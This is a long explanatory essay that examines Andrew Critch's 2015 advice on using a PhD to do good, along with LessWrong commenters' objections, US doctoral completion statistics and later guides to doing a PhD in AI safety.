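# "Deliberate Grad School": Andrew Critch's advice on using a PhD to do good

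## What does "Deliberate Grad School" advise, and what was it answering?

The mathematician Andrew Critch published "Deliberate Grad School", an essay of about 900 words, in autumn 2015 on his website and on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning well and in the long-term effects of technology. In it, he suggests eight ways for doctoral students to use a PhD to prepare for work that does a great deal of good, inside or outside universities.

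*Deliberate Grad School* starts from an opinion Critch often heard among friends who cared about rationality, effective altruism and existential risk. They thought that "grad school is a waste of time" for anyone who wants a real effect on the world, and that deliberate practice outside any institution is the better way to learn. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out which uses of time and money help others most. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

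Deliberate practice means structured training aimed at a specific weakness, with feedback. A person who writes unclear proofs might write one every day, have a stronger mathematician mark the unclear steps, and rewrite it. Cal Newport, who wrote a study-advice blog while a doctoral student at MIT, says this kind of practice happens beyond the point where work is "good enough" and requires skills a person does not yet have. Someone who can train this way alone may well see courses, exams and teaching duties as wasted time.

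The replies on LessWrong suggest that Critch was answering a view people actually held. One regular commenter under his essay had been complaining "for ages" about the forum's anti-academic sentiment, and pointed to a post titled "Philosophy: a diseased discipline" by Luke Muehlhauser, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Another commenter recalled an interview in which Muehlhauser described learning "better and faster as an autodidact". A third admitted overlooking much of the value in academia. Regulars plainly recognized the friends' opinion, though a few comments cannot show how common it was.

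The archive of LessWrong (2015) lists the post under Critch's username, Academian, with the date 4 October 2015, 10:11 UTC. It has 38 points and 155 comments there, but a large share of the comments are about whether mathematical objects exist, so their number is a poor measure of interest in graduate school. The copy on Critch's site has no date. A LessWrong reader noted that the forum version was a cross-post, so the original may be slightly older. It is probably not much older, because Critch calls himself a research fellow at MIRI in the text, and MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that he had joined that month.

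### How a funded US PhD works

The advice assumes the American system, in which a good doctoral program usually waives tuition and pays a stipend. A commenter on Critch's essay put the stipend at around $25,000 a year in 2015. In return, the student may have to work as a teaching assistant, leading or grading undergraduate classes, or as a research assistant to a professor, often doing their own thesis research. A fellowship can free a student from both. The same commenter wrote that "the real cost" is about five years of one's life.

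PhD students typically take graduate courses and must pass qualifying exams before starting the dissertation, a long piece of original research supervised by a professor, the advisor. If the advisor's grants pay for the student's time, they also influence what the student works on. Teaching loads vary a good deal. A doctoral student in statistics described a department that expected teaching in every semester except in the first and last years, while acquaintances in computer science taught for one or two semesters in the whole degree. Critch advises students on how to use the time left after these duties and how to get more from the duties themselves.

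### The career behind the advice

Nearly every example in the essay comes from Critch's own experience. He did a PhD in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2008 to 2013, under Bernd Sturmfels. In 2011 and 2012, while still a student, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and planning techniques. He then won a three-year research post at the Mathematical Biosciences Institute in Ohio, worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street in 2014 and 2015, and joined MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit that does mathematical research on making advanced AI safe.

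In the essay, Critch writes that he decided not to take the research post and tried trading instead. His website adds a step between the two: he took leave from the post in September 2013 to build up CFAR, and moved to New York only in April 2014. Critch (2016), in *Resume*, marked the post as "deferred". This small difference bears on the advice because a project he had begun in his spare time as a doctoral student became his first occupation after the degree.

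### The eight pieces of advice

Critch's first tip is to choose a program that leaves spare time, since much of his later advice requires it. He recommends mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science, where he thinks students have a great deal of freedom if they can pass the qualifying exams "without too much studying". Biology and chemistry can require laboratory work that even a clever student can't speed up. Critch doesn't mention it here, but he used this freedom himself when he left for Rome less than two years into his Berkeley PhD and was a visiting scholar there from January to August 2010. A student with cell cultures to keep alive could not easily have done that. CFAR's *Deliberate Grad School*, which recommended the essay to CFAR's readers, reprinted this tip as a sample. The tip depends heavily on the condition about exams, which several LessWrong readers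 immediately disputed.

On choosing a subject, Critch advises students to learn about high-impact topics and names AI safety and the reduction of existential risk as his favorites, without arguing for them. He says that students who cannot write a thesis on such a topic can pick a related, more popular one, which brings useful personal connections, and study the neglected topic in their free time if their program is flexible enough to leave any. Critch's own thesis applied algebraic geometry to causal inference and machine learning models, which looks like an example of a related, popular topic. But he writes on his website that he switched to this subject in 2011 because machine learning had become "so incredibly cool" that he could not stop thinking about it.

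Critch treats teaching as training, though many doctoral students see it as something they do in return for the stipend. He argues that people who practice presentations on friends learn little about winning people over, because friends are already on their side, whereas a calculus class has no interest in whoever is teaching it. He calls such students a "non-captive audience", which fits one commenter's report that hardly anyone comes to a teaching assistant's sessions unless attendance counts towards the grade. Critch found the skill of winning people over especially useful for presenting AI safety research, then outside the mainstream, because he had to lead listeners step by step through arguments that were new to them. A reader with teaching experience added that a teacher has something definite to communicate and can later measure how well it got across. This feedback on a specific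 skill makes teaching calculus close to the deliberate practice that Critch's friends wanted to do elsewhere.

Critch's boldest claim concerns free time, which he urges students to use to accomplish things. His example is helping to start CFAR. He writes that he could volunteer for weeks at a time, which an ordinary office job or a startup would never have allowed. A short online biography, *Andrew Critch*, also credits him with co-founding SPARC, a summer program for mathematically talented teenagers, in the same years. Critch adds that some people who attended CFAR's workshops went on to help create the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks from powerful technologies, and to help secure a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for AI safety research. According to the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site, five people founded the institute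 in 2014: Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Critch does not specify which of them had attended a workshop, or what the workshop changed. His example is good evidence that a mathematics student at Berkeley could help start a lasting organization. But the donation also depended on many other people's decisions, and some of those people might have acted the same way without CFAR.

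Critch also advises organizing a graduate seminar, a regular series of talks by and for fellow students. He reasons that conferences spread important new research, and that running seminars is an easy way to practice running conferences. His example is again the Future of Life Institute, which held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. The conference brought together many of the researchers behind the institute's open letter on the subject, and Musk made his donation there. Several of the organizers were graduate students. The example supports the importance of conferences well enough, and it shows that students can run one. It is weaker evidence that seminars are useful practice, because Critch doesn't mention whether he or those organizers had ever run one.

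Critch also advises students to get exposure to experts. He writes that a "top 10 US school" has world experts on a great range of subjects, and students can hear them at departmental colloquia, which are regular research talks. While studying mathematics, he went to colloquia in cognitive science and neuroscience. He later found those perspectives useful at CFAR, which bases its techniques partly on findings in cognitive science. This is the only place where he mentions a school's rank, and doing so implicitly narrows his audience.

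The other is to learn how productive researchers work. A student who sees many of them up close can copy what suits and ignore the rest. Critch learned from Sturmfels that he could finish a paper much faster by passing a rough draft quickly back and forth with a coauthor than by agonizing over each revision before showing it to anyone. Later writers on research careers often speak of "research taste", meaning skill at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Critch does not use the phrase. His advice to study productive researchers comes closest to it, but the habit he learned from Sturmfels helps with writing papers faster, not with choosing which papers to write.

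Finally, Critch reminds students that they do not have to stay in academia, and he explains how a capable person can go wrong by trying to. A post-doc is a temporary research job after the PhD, usually a step towards a professorship, and a student who wants good offers has to work on what hiring departments find interesting. But a topic often has high impact because it is important and neglected, and neglected topics are seldom fashionable. Students find the pull towards safe topics hard to notice, because professors run graduate school and becoming a professor is the path students see most clearly. They may hold themselves to that career's standards without having chosen it.

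Critch uses himself as a cautionary example. He got his top choice of post-doc and then turned to "earning to give", taking a well-paid job so he could donate much of the income. He thinks he "might have done more valuable work" during the PhD if he had ruled out a typical post-doc beforehand. He was driven enough to co-found a nonprofit on the side as a student, yet by his own account the standard path may still have shaped his research.

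### The logic of the argument

Critch agrees with his friends that graduate school will not make anyone do good, and he says it "still isn't for everyone, and far from it". But he claims that a self-driven person who spends the time deliberately acquiring skills and connections can make a PhD highly productive, "perhaps more so than many alternatives". A student who drifts through a program and gains little doesn't contradict this claim, since Critch warns students against waiting passively for a program to turn them into something.

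More conventional advice gives the student less to choose. Newport, in *Some Thoughts On Grad School*, tells doctoral students that others will judge them at the end on the quality and quantity of their research, and "that's basically it". Most of Critch's list, including calculus classes, colloquia in other departments and a nonprofit on the side, would count for little by that standard and might well be considered a distraction. Newport has in mind success as a researcher, while Critch has in mind whatever the student goes on to do, which may not be research.

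Critch closes with advice for people who had seriously considered graduate school but dropped the idea because they wanted to "do something more useful". Before deciding, they should picture the most useful version of graduate school that they "could reliably make" for themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical PhD is worth 3 to the world, the best job on offer 5, and a PhD in which everything goes right 9. Critch's friends compare the job with the typical PhD and take the job. A daydreamer compares it with the perfect PhD and enrolls. Critch wants each person to compare it with the PhD they could count on making, which would be worth somewhere between 3 and 9 and would beat the job only if it were worth more than 5.

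The rule is sensible, but Critch doesn't apply it to the alternative. The drive that lets a person get more than usual from a PhD would also help them get more than usual from a job or a year of independent study. If the comparison uses the best dependable version of the PhD, it should use the best dependable version of the alternative too, and the 5 in the example may then become a 7. To still recommend the PhD, Critch needs it to offer things that a determined person would struggle to find elsewhere. Anyone can organize a seminar, and outsiders can often attend a colloquium, but it is much harder to find several years of paid time with few fixed hours, or a close view of how good researchers work. When a LessWrong reader asked, half joking, whether one could simply lurk around a campus, another replied that much useful knowledge is tacit and hard to absorb "without being pretty directly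 involved". That reply is probably the best answer to the friends' case for learning alone.

The word "reliably" also makes the test harder to pass than it looks. Critch's evidence is his own successful career, which began in a leading mathematics department, and the successes of people around him. He describes nobody who followed a similar plan and failed. Applicants have to estimate what a PhD will reliably offer before they know how hard the exams will be, how much teaching the department will require or what their advisor will want, so the experience of ordinary doctoral students is relevant even to an unusually driven applicant.

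## Does a PhD give the freedom and training that the essay assumes?

Critch's plan needs a program that leaves students free time and puts them close to researchers worth learning from. Many of the people who replied to him on LessWrong in 2015 had been to graduate school, and they disagreed about how common such programs are.

### Free time and qualifying exams

The main objection came from a commenter whom another reader calls eli_sennesh. This commenter had never seen anyone in a rigorous program who had a lot of free time and could pass the qualifying exams without a great deal of study. They suspected that Critch's description fitted only "a narrow slice of lucky individuals". When asked for details, they said they had only done a master's degree and were relying on what they had heard from the many academics they knew.

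A computer science student at Stanford reported almost the opposite. Students there spent at most two weeks studying for the qualifying exams, and otherwise did research and took a few classes. A fellowship paid for this student's time, so no professor's grant determined the topic. The only penalty for five years of uninteresting research would be trouble getting an academic job, a worry that Critch tells students not to be ruled by. The student added that Stanford required unusually few classes for a top computer science department.

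A commenter who studied computer science in Buffalo, New York, had none of this free time. For the first two years, students there took four classes a semester, taught at least one, and studied for seven qualifying exams, five lasting half a day and two lasting 24 hours. Few did research before their third year, because professors had little interest in students who hadn't yet passed, and the average PhD took eight years. The commenter did some independent research anyway, but eventually had to throw it all out because no professor was interested enough to supervise it. This is a serious problem for Critch's advice on topics, since a student with spare time and a good neglected question still can't write a thesis on it without a willing advisor.

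The commenters' main explanation was money. Only two professors in the Buffalo department had grants, so few students could get onto a funded project. At MIT, where grants are plentiful, professors can put new students straight to work on research. eli_sennesh thought easy exams come from "something very like economic privilege", because a prestigious school can afford to keep nearly everyone it admits, while a poorer one uses exams to remove students it cannot support.

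Money can't be the whole explanation, though. A commenter who had studied computer science at UCLA remembered two five-hour exams on consecutive days, covering the whole field from databases to AI. The department later dropped this format because it did not prepare anyone for research and drove out good people. The commenter attributed such exams to historical accident and inertia. If so, an applicant can't infer the exam rules from a department's reputation and has to ask about them.

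The students also differ. According to a graduate of one of the top five physics programs, everyone there passed the exam and about half chose to take it in their first year, but these students were not a random sample. An exam that takes a well-prepared student two weeks might take another student months, even in the same department.

Accounts from mathematics, Critch's own field, suggest that months of preparation for qualifying exams are not unusual. In a 2016 post for the American Mathematical Society's graduate student blog, a student describes starting six months in advance and spending every night on old papers. *A Ramble About Qualifying Exams*, a post on the mathematics blog Math3ma, is more encouraging. Its writer claims no exceptional talent and had never taken a graduate course before the PhD, but still considers the exams manageable. The start was hard, though, and one professor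 covered all the algebra the writer knew from college in three weeks. A student like this may well pass, but probably won't have much time for founding nonprofits in the first year or two.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people count as free time. The Stanford student asked eli_sennesh whether thesis work with a deadline should count. A student who is free to choose their own research problem may still work on it for fifty hours a week, and Critch's plan needs hours left over for other projects. When a prospective student asked whether one could read interesting books indefinitely until finding something publishable, the physics graduate called the idea a "red flag" and wrote that research is 1% big idea and 99% slowly grinding it out, with regular meetings along the way.

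Following one of Critch's tips can also leave less time for the others. He recommends teaching, but a doctoral student in statistics had worked to get out of about half of their teaching appointments, because grading took so much time and industry internships paid better and gave research experience. The physics graduate described teaching as low-pressure because "literally no one cares" if an assistant does it badly. That indifference protects a student's time, but it may also mean that someone who wants to teach well gets little feedback from the department.

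Critch sorts programs mainly by field. The comments suggest that the department and the source of funding matter at least as much, because the Stanford and Buffalo students were in the same field. Fellowships like the Stanford student's are also scarce, so an applicant can't plan on winning one the way they can plan to choose mathematics over biology. One commenter estimated that about 4% of science PhD students win one of the big national awards, and the physics graduate called the process "a crapshoot".

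### The cost in years

National figures roughly match the commenter's estimate that a PhD really takes about five years. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, runs the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which students complete as they approach graduation. NCSES reports that US universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in the academic year that ended in June 2024. The table below gives the median number of years these graduates took. The science figures come from NCSES's *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate*, and the humanities figures come from its *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

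| Field | Since entering the doctoral program | Since starting any graduate study | Since the bachelor's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Computer and information sciences | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Physical sciences | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Humanities and arts | 6.8 | 9.7 | 11.3 |

The median for mathematics was also 5.3 years in 2014 and 2019, so the 2015 estimate is not out of date. In computer science, the gap between 5.7 and 7.0 years is probably because many people do a master's degree somewhere else first. For them, graduate study takes closer to seven years than five in total.

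These figures give little support to the idea that Critch's flexible fields are also quick ones. Computer science takes as long as the physical sciences, which include chemistry. Mathematics is half a year faster than biology overall, but among US citizens and permanent residents the medians are almost the same, at 5.7 years for mathematics and 5.8 for biology. Philosophy, which Critch also recommends, is in the slowest group in the table. None of this refutes him, because his claim was about free hours during the degree, and a mathematician may have far more of those than a biologist even if both take almost six years.

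The eight years at Buffalo look extreme beside these numbers, but they may have been fairly ordinary if the commenter, who gives no dates, studied in the 1990s. NCSES puts the national median time to a computer science PhD, counted from the start of graduate study, at 8.1 years in 1994 and 8.2 in 1999.

All of these medians can mislead applicants, because the survey behind NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* covers only people who received a doctorate and omits those who left without one. A department that expelled its slower students after the qualifying exams would seem faster, since only the quicker ones would answer the survey. To find the chance of finishing, researchers have to follow everyone who enrolls.

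The chance of finishing matters a good deal for Critch's closing test. Suppose the invented job is again worth 5 to the world, and a deliberate student's PhD would be worth 7 if finished and 2 if abandoned. With a 60% chance of finishing, the PhD is worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5 on average, which is no better than the job. With a 90% chance, it is worth 6.5. Students can more or less ignore this risk if they are confident of passing and their department keeps nearly everyone, but not if they are in a department like Buffalo's.

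It is also hard to say how the medians apply to the kind of student Critch has in mind. A driven person may finish sooner than most, but someone who teaches well, runs a seminar and starts an organization may finish later, because those things take time and do not advance the thesis.

Leaving can also cost more in other countries. One reader asked whether a student who failed would owe the university for the stipend and tuition. Nobody answered for the United States, but a reader said that at the Ukrainian academy of sciences, a student who completes the program without defending a thesis must either work for three years in a government institution or pay back the stipend.

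### The advisor

In Critch's essay, the advisor is one of several productive researchers whose methods a student can sample. Some readers thought this greatly understated the advisor's importance. One wrote that students who don't attach themselves to "a powerful and wise mentor" are doing graduate school wrong, since people aged about 22 have little idea how to direct a career. This reader had known a professor, himself the student of a Nobel laureate, who took his students out for coffee almost every day to talk about research. The professor's students generally accomplished much more than average, though a professor like that may also attract better students.

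The same reader pointed out that advisors don't necessarily know which of their own habits are the good ones. A student who follows Critch's method of watching many researchers and copying whatever looks useful may therefore miss what matters most, and might learn more from several years close to one very good researcher.

But depending on one advisor is risky. Another commenter warned that most advisors are middle-aged or older, and that some die or move away at short notice. Universities can then be very bad at finding a replacement. A famous advisor may also be away giving speeches most of the time and unpleasant when present.

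The commenters who had worked under advisors gave mixed reports. One saw only two kinds of advisor at Buffalo, neither of which taught much. Some had students write code for the advisor's project and delayed their graduation as long as possible, while others encouraged whatever the student was doing and put their own names on the papers.

Another commenter replied about "a friend", evidently themselves, who had an exploitative advisor and took more than six years to graduate. They said they had learned a tremendous amount from the drudgery and were glad to have done the PhD, despite "a lot of suffering and struggle". But this is the view of one person who graduated, and people who broke down or quit under similar advisors might disagree.

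The same commenter gave the thread's clearest example of an advisor passing on judgment. A close friend doubted that *Science*, one of the most prestigious journals, would take a paper. The advisor, who had also trained under a Nobel laureate, told the friend to submit it anyway, and the journal accepted it. Someone studying alone would probably not have got that advice.

A student may have to give up some freedom to get this kind of help. An advisor who pays a student from a grant has a reason to meet them every week, but the meetings will be about the advisor's project. At the other extreme, the physics graduate wrote that a student with a bad advisor can do anything they like for about seven years, until people realize the student has made no progress and the department probably sends them off with a master's degree. In the third year, the student might mistake that neglect for the flexibility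 that Critch recommends.

One reader therefore advised choosing a program more for its advisors than for its university, and suggested that people interested in AI safety contact professors who had received research grants from the Future of Life Institute. Looking for such professors seems a better guide than Critch's list of fields, because it identifies people who might supervise the work and have money for it.

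### How far "reliably" helps

One commenter wrote about Critch's closing test, "Planning fallacy is going to eat you alive if you use this technique." The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own projects to go more smoothly than they do.

The word "reliably" may not be enough to meet this objection, because it depends on people leaving out the version in which everything goes right, and they seem to be bad at that. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, reports an experiment in which Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people for both a realistic "best guess" about a project and a hoped-for "best case". The two sets of predictions were indistinguishable, because people still pictured everything going to plan when they tried to be realistic.

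If the same is true of a five-year plan, an applicant who tries to imagine a dependable PhD will imagine a perfect one, with exams passed in two weeks and an advisor who likes their topic. The result probably applies to a PhD, because a dissertation is a long project with many chances for delay, though predicting how useful a PhD will be isn't quite the same as predicting how a single project will go.

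An applicant could better apply the test by finding out how long an advisor's last ten students took, how much they taught, how many left without the degree, and whether any completed a serious project on the side. If none did, the applicant needs a good reason to expect to be the first. Being driven may not be enough, since many of those students probably thought they were driven too.

The planning fallacy applies to the alternatives too, so the commenter's objection doesn't favor them. Someone who plans to spend two years learning machine learning alone is just as likely to imagine everything going well. They also have no exam date or advisor to show them that they have fallen behind, so their plan is perhaps less reliable than a plan to do a PhD.

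### Critch as evidence

Critch finished his PhD in slightly less time than today's median for mathematics, so helping to start CFAR does not seem to have delayed him. This is evidence that a mathematics student at Berkeley could do what he recommends.

The essay gives much less evidence of how often the plan works. In a poorer department, with four classes a semester, teaching and seven exams, Critch might not have had weeks at a time to volunteer. People also tend to write advice about what worked for them. A student who spent their free time on a nonprofit that failed, and then left without a degree, would have had less reason to publish advice on graduate school. The commenters are not a random sample either, since they were LessWrong readers who cared enough about the subject to reply.

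We also can't know what Critch would have done without the PhD. He compares his freedom as a student only with a nine-to-five job or a startup, but his friends were recommending independent study, which can leave more time free than a PhD if a person has savings or part-time work. Someone with his ability and drive might also have co-founded CFAR while studying independently.

A fairer test would follow people admitted to the same programs and compare those who enrolled with those who declined. Both groups would have been good enough to get in, so differences in ability would matter less. This comparison would still be flawed, because people who turn down a funded place at a top department often have something unusually good to do instead.

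## Who used the advice, and how did later guides change it?

Nobody seems to have tracked what readers of Critch's essay did afterward. The surviving evidence mostly shows that people shared it, and some shows that later writers gave similar advice. But people can share an essay without acting on it, and two people who have been through graduate school can arrive at the same advice independently, so only a reader's own account could show that the essay changed a decision.

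### Where people passed it on

The first recommendation came in 2015 from CFAR, which called the essay "useful" in a short notice on its website and sent readers to Critch's site for the other seven tips. The notice introduced Critch as CFAR's co-founder, so the recommendation was not independent.

The LessWrong page for Critch's essay lists only two links to it from elsewhere on the forum. One is in a comment with a score of zero, posted on 18 October 2015, two weeks after the essay appeared. The comment is in *Grad Student Advice Repository*, a thread that Stabilizer (2013) started to collect tips from current and former students. The other is in a February 2019 post about how self-taught people can find out whether they have become experts. Its writer argues that knowledge is now easy to get, while experts with time to check a learner's work are scarce. This is a difficulty for Critch's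 friends who wanted to learn alone, but the post is about expertise in general and has little on how to use a PhD.

The essay lasted longer on Linda Linsefors's page of links for newcomers to AI safety. In the version of 13 December 2024, nine years after Critch wrote the essay, she still listed it under PhD advice, alongside Critch's "Leveraging Academia", her own "Should you do a PhD?" and a survival guide by the machine learning researcher Andrej Karpathy. But the page has well over a hundred links, and Linsefors tells people who feel overwhelmed to read only the highlighted ones. She says she maintains the page sporadically, so the essay may be there partly because nobody has removed it.

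Some of the page's visitors probably come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with high social impact. Its website hosts Leike's *AI safety syllabus* (2016), a reading guide for students. Since April 2024, a note at the top has warned that the syllabus is old and recommended, among other things, resources collected by the team at AI Safety Support. Linsefors's page describes AI Safety Support as "that's us", so the note very likely leads to that page. Readers who follow it still have to find Critch's essay among the links under the heading on PhDs.

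80,000 Hours' 2025 list, *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, has 67 entries, none of them by Critch. It includes Adam Gleave on whether to do a PhD, Lewis Hammond's advice on doing one in AI safety, and Karpathy on PhDs. The organization chose the entries by asking its career advisors what they recommend most often. The list is deliberately incomplete, but the omission of Critch's essay suggests that by 2025 these advisors were usually sending people to other guides.

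### Whether anyone acted on it

No student seems to have written publicly that the essay led them to enroll, choose a different program or start a side project. The closest statements are comments from two readers under Critch's essay, neither of whom mentioned a new plan. One admitted having overlooked much of academia's value, and the other, looking back, agreed that teaching had been worthwhile.

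Students sometimes write about such changes. One wrote on LessWrong that they had redirected their PhD towards AI safety despite significant pressure from their institution, which is close to what Critch recommends. But the student credited nearly every change to the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality.

The lack of such accounts is only weak evidence that the essay had no effect. Critch wrote it to share advice he had "been repeating a lot lately", so some students probably heard the advice from him in conversation and had no reason to link to the essay. A student might also follow one of his suggestions, such as passing rough drafts to a coauthor sooner, without writing about it.

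### The offer to students at Berkeley

Critch's most practical follow-up was *Interested in AI Alignment?*, which urged people who wanted to work on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems do what people intend, to apply to Berkeley. If they got into a PhD program in computer science, mathematics, logic or statistics, Critch offered to personally help them find an advisor who supported this research and to introduce them to others nearby with similar interests. He made the same offer to post-docs in seven fields, including cybersecurity and moral philosophy.

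The post is undated but almost certainly from late 2016. Critch was still at MIRI, which he says he left in 2017, and application deadlines were approaching. He also described the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as "just forming". CHAI launched in August 2016.

Critch wrote that he could not have confidently made this offer two years earlier, when it was hard to find tenured professors who would accept a student to work on alignment. Advances in machine learning and much news coverage had since interested more senior academics. This removes a large obstacle to following the essay's advice on topics. The commenter from Buffalo never found such a professor, but a student who does can work on a neglected topic during the day, so they depend much less on an unusually flexible program.

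The offer also weakens the essay's warning that neglected topics may not win good post-doc offers, at least for AI safety. The warning may still hold for other neglected topics. About a year after the essay, Critch called alignment research "officially cool" and invited people to apply for post-docs in it. He went back to a university in 2017, when he joined CHAI, and by autumn 2018 Berkeley had a course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence.

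Critch said explicitly that he would not help anyone get in, because his time was limited and admission was a "reasonable filter" for deciding whom to spend it on. Some years later, this kind of filter became contentious on LessWrong. In *notes (from a very jr researcher) on alignment training pipeline*, a newcomer reported that a senior researcher had told them people can learn to understand the alignment problem only through one-to-one mentoring. If so, mentors' time limits how many people the field can train, and the newcomer worried that mentors might be choosing whom to train by their credentials. The newcomer wrote that nobody had argued that admissions staff at top schools could be trusted with this choice.

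One reader replied that Critch wanted people to get his attention with good technical writing. Another then remembered the Berkeley offer as a promise to take on anyone who got in. After seeing the offer's text, the first reader conceded that Critch used Berkeley as a filter, but pointed out that he had offered only to connect people at Berkeley with others there.

That correction is fair, and it explains why the offer was local. Critch knew professors at Berkeley and could not have done as much for a student in Buffalo. But it doesn't fully answer the newcomer, because Critch also wrote that he was counting on admissions to "screen for the most promising researchers". Admissions committees judge general academic promise, mostly from grades, letters and earlier research, and someone could do badly on all of these and still have good ideas about alignment. Technical writing is a fairer test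 for such a person, although a busy mentor has to read it. Critch does not seem to have published how many students took up his offer or how they did, so it is hard to say how well the screening worked.

### Learning first, contributing later

Critch revised his advice to students again in an email about careers, which a correspondent posted on LessWrong with his permission. In it, he referred readers to "Leveraging Academia", the piece that Linsefors lists beside the essay. He worried about people telling anyone concerned about AI safety to go into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. He expected these recruits to feel pressure to pretend that their work was relevant to safety. Companies and university departments would then be full of people who seemed to care, creating a false sense of security. He had seen environmentalists do something similar when they studied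 the roots of an arbitrary tree species and told themselves they were working on climate change.

Critch's solution for an individual student was to get into a good graduate school for AI research and not worry about contributing at first. He considered early research worthwhile if it filled gaps in the student's own understanding, even if nobody else found it useful. He thought students should judge their work by its value to others only once they knew enough to make real advances. The 2015 essay had put more weight on results during the degree and favored flexible fields such as mathematics, whereas Critch was now advising people to go directly into AI.

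A LessWrong reader objected that some people are extremely good at absorbing material as students but get "completely lost" when they have to find a new problem. Critch had partly allowed for this, saying that students can learn by producing things of little value to others. But he gave no test for when to move on from this kind of work, and a student who enjoys learning could easily put that off for years.

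The clearest sign of Critch's influence on later advice comes from this email. A guide to doing a PhD in AI safety, written by someone who was then doing one, repeats part of the email almost word for word, including the suggestion to do things because "they might help me personally to understand safety better". Its writer explains that most of the guide's advice comes from other people, mostly without attribution. Later students may therefore have read Critch's advice without knowing it was his, though that advice came from the email and not from "Deliberate Grad School".

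### What later guides kept and changed

Looser similarities are much weaker evidence of influence, because other people had given some of the same advice on LessWrong before Critch wrote the essay. In the thread Stabilizer started in 2013, a mathematician who had left academia after a three-year post-doc told students to try an industry job one summer, early in the degree, so they would know what they were choosing between. A first-year student at Stanford recommended applying for fellowships because they "dramatically increase your flexibility".

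A graduate student at MIT who works on catastrophic risks from biology later wrote a guide for effective altruists that differs from Critch's mainly in its starting point. Critch begins with the kind of program to look for, while the MIT student first asks what the reader wants from a PhD and suggests six possibilities: a specific technical skill, general research ability, a network of technical colleagues, a credential, publications, and near-term impact. The student advises readers to work out which of these they would give up if they had to, and thinks this is very useful to know even for people who never have to choose.

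Two invented students show how much the answer matters. Kevin wants to lead organizations and influence policy, so he needs a credential quickly. He should choose a short program at a well-known university, publish what it requires as fast as possible, put little effort into classes and volunteer in the remaining time. This is close to how Critch used his own PhD. Anita wants to develop medical countermeasures and already has a paper in *Nature*, but all her research has been on computers. She should join a laboratory that can teach her experimental work, even if it is slow. Critch counts laboratory hours as a drawback, which makes sense for a mathematician who wants to start a nonprofit, but they are Anita's main reason to do a PhD.

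The MIT student also suggests judging how much freedom an advisor gives by whether junior members of the lab have started their own projects and become first authors on the papers. This is more informative than the program's field, and an applicant can look up most of it.

The guide is much harsher than Critch about academic incentives. The MIT student writes that these incentives "will poison your brain" and recommends staying in close touch with effective altruists outside the university. The student's advice is to either finish as quickly as possible or be "exceedingly deliberate" about which incentives to follow.

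A fourth-year doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley replied that incentives are misaligned everywhere, and gave an example from quantitative finance. One firm paid its trading groups according to their profit divided by the risk of their own strategies, so the groups secretly swapped strategies to look safer. If two groups each expect a profit of 10 with a risk of 10, their results are unrelated, and each takes half of the other's strategy, both still expect 10 but their risk falls to about 7. Their scores rise by about 40%, although the firm as a whole holds what it held before. The student thought a PhD looks reasonable by comparison. It is hard to get fired, some advisors allow almost any topic, and after three to five years the student has to convince a panel of experts, whom they largely choose themselves, that the work was worth a degree.

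The MIT student answered that some people would do better to ask an altruistic funder for money and do the research independently than to join any of these institutions. That is good advice for someone who already has a promising idea and people to work with. The MIT student acknowledged that someone who has neither could use a PhD to find them. The Berkeley student had also pointed out that funders want to see publications or other signs of progress, so independent researchers still face some of the pressure.

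The guide for AI safety students accepts more of ordinary academic life. Its writer sees no harm in publishing papers that excite other researchers more than the student, because those researchers may then listen when the student turns to something more important. The danger is that students come to believe the popular work is the important work. To guard against this, the writer advises them to write their own research agenda, different from their supervisor's, that explains why the research matters and how each project fits in. The writer suggests setting aside at least a day for the first draft and reviewing progress every three or six months. Critch's eight tips include no such routine, and a student could follow this one in almost any department.

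The same guide recommends limited teaching. Its writer agrees with Critch that the practice in communication is "not to be underestimated", but thinks that one or two courses early in the PhD provide most of the benefit. This seems right for students who can choose how much to teach, since a fifth semester of grading calculus probably teaches them much less than the first. Students whose department requires teaching every semester don't have this choice.

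Neither guide includes Critch's tip about organizing a seminar, and they differ on his advice about free time. Kevin volunteers for outside projects, while the other guide advises AI safety students to keep to one main research project and one side project, which would leave little room for founding a nonprofit. Both writers were still students, so they could describe the pressures of a PhD from experience, but unlike Critch in 2015, they had not yet seen which parts of it would be useful afterwards.

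## Should someone aiming at AI safety research do a PhD now?

Critch's closing test is to compare the best PhD a person could reliably make with whatever else they could do. In 2015, the alternative his friends mostly had in mind was independent study. Someone aiming at AI safety research today can also apply for engineering jobs at AI companies, jobs at nonprofits and short paid fellowships with a mentor, so the alternatives to a PhD are stronger.

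### From a PhD first to three months

In a review from about 2021, 80,000 Hours said the first step towards technical AI safety research was usually a PhD in machine learning at a good school. People could enter the field without one, but academic centers and DeepMind, which had many of the best positions, would probably require it for research roles. Engineers didn't need one. One of the review's examples was Daniel Ziegler, who dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and got the job.

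The fuller review that followed in 2023, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, was still online in August 2026. It distinguishes research leads, who propose and direct projects, from research contributors, who mainly carry them out. For future leads, a PhD is "practically the default" because it gives them practice at setting and pursuing their own agenda. Contributors can often prepare better in a software or machine learning job. For instance, DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview people for engineering roles if they shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours.

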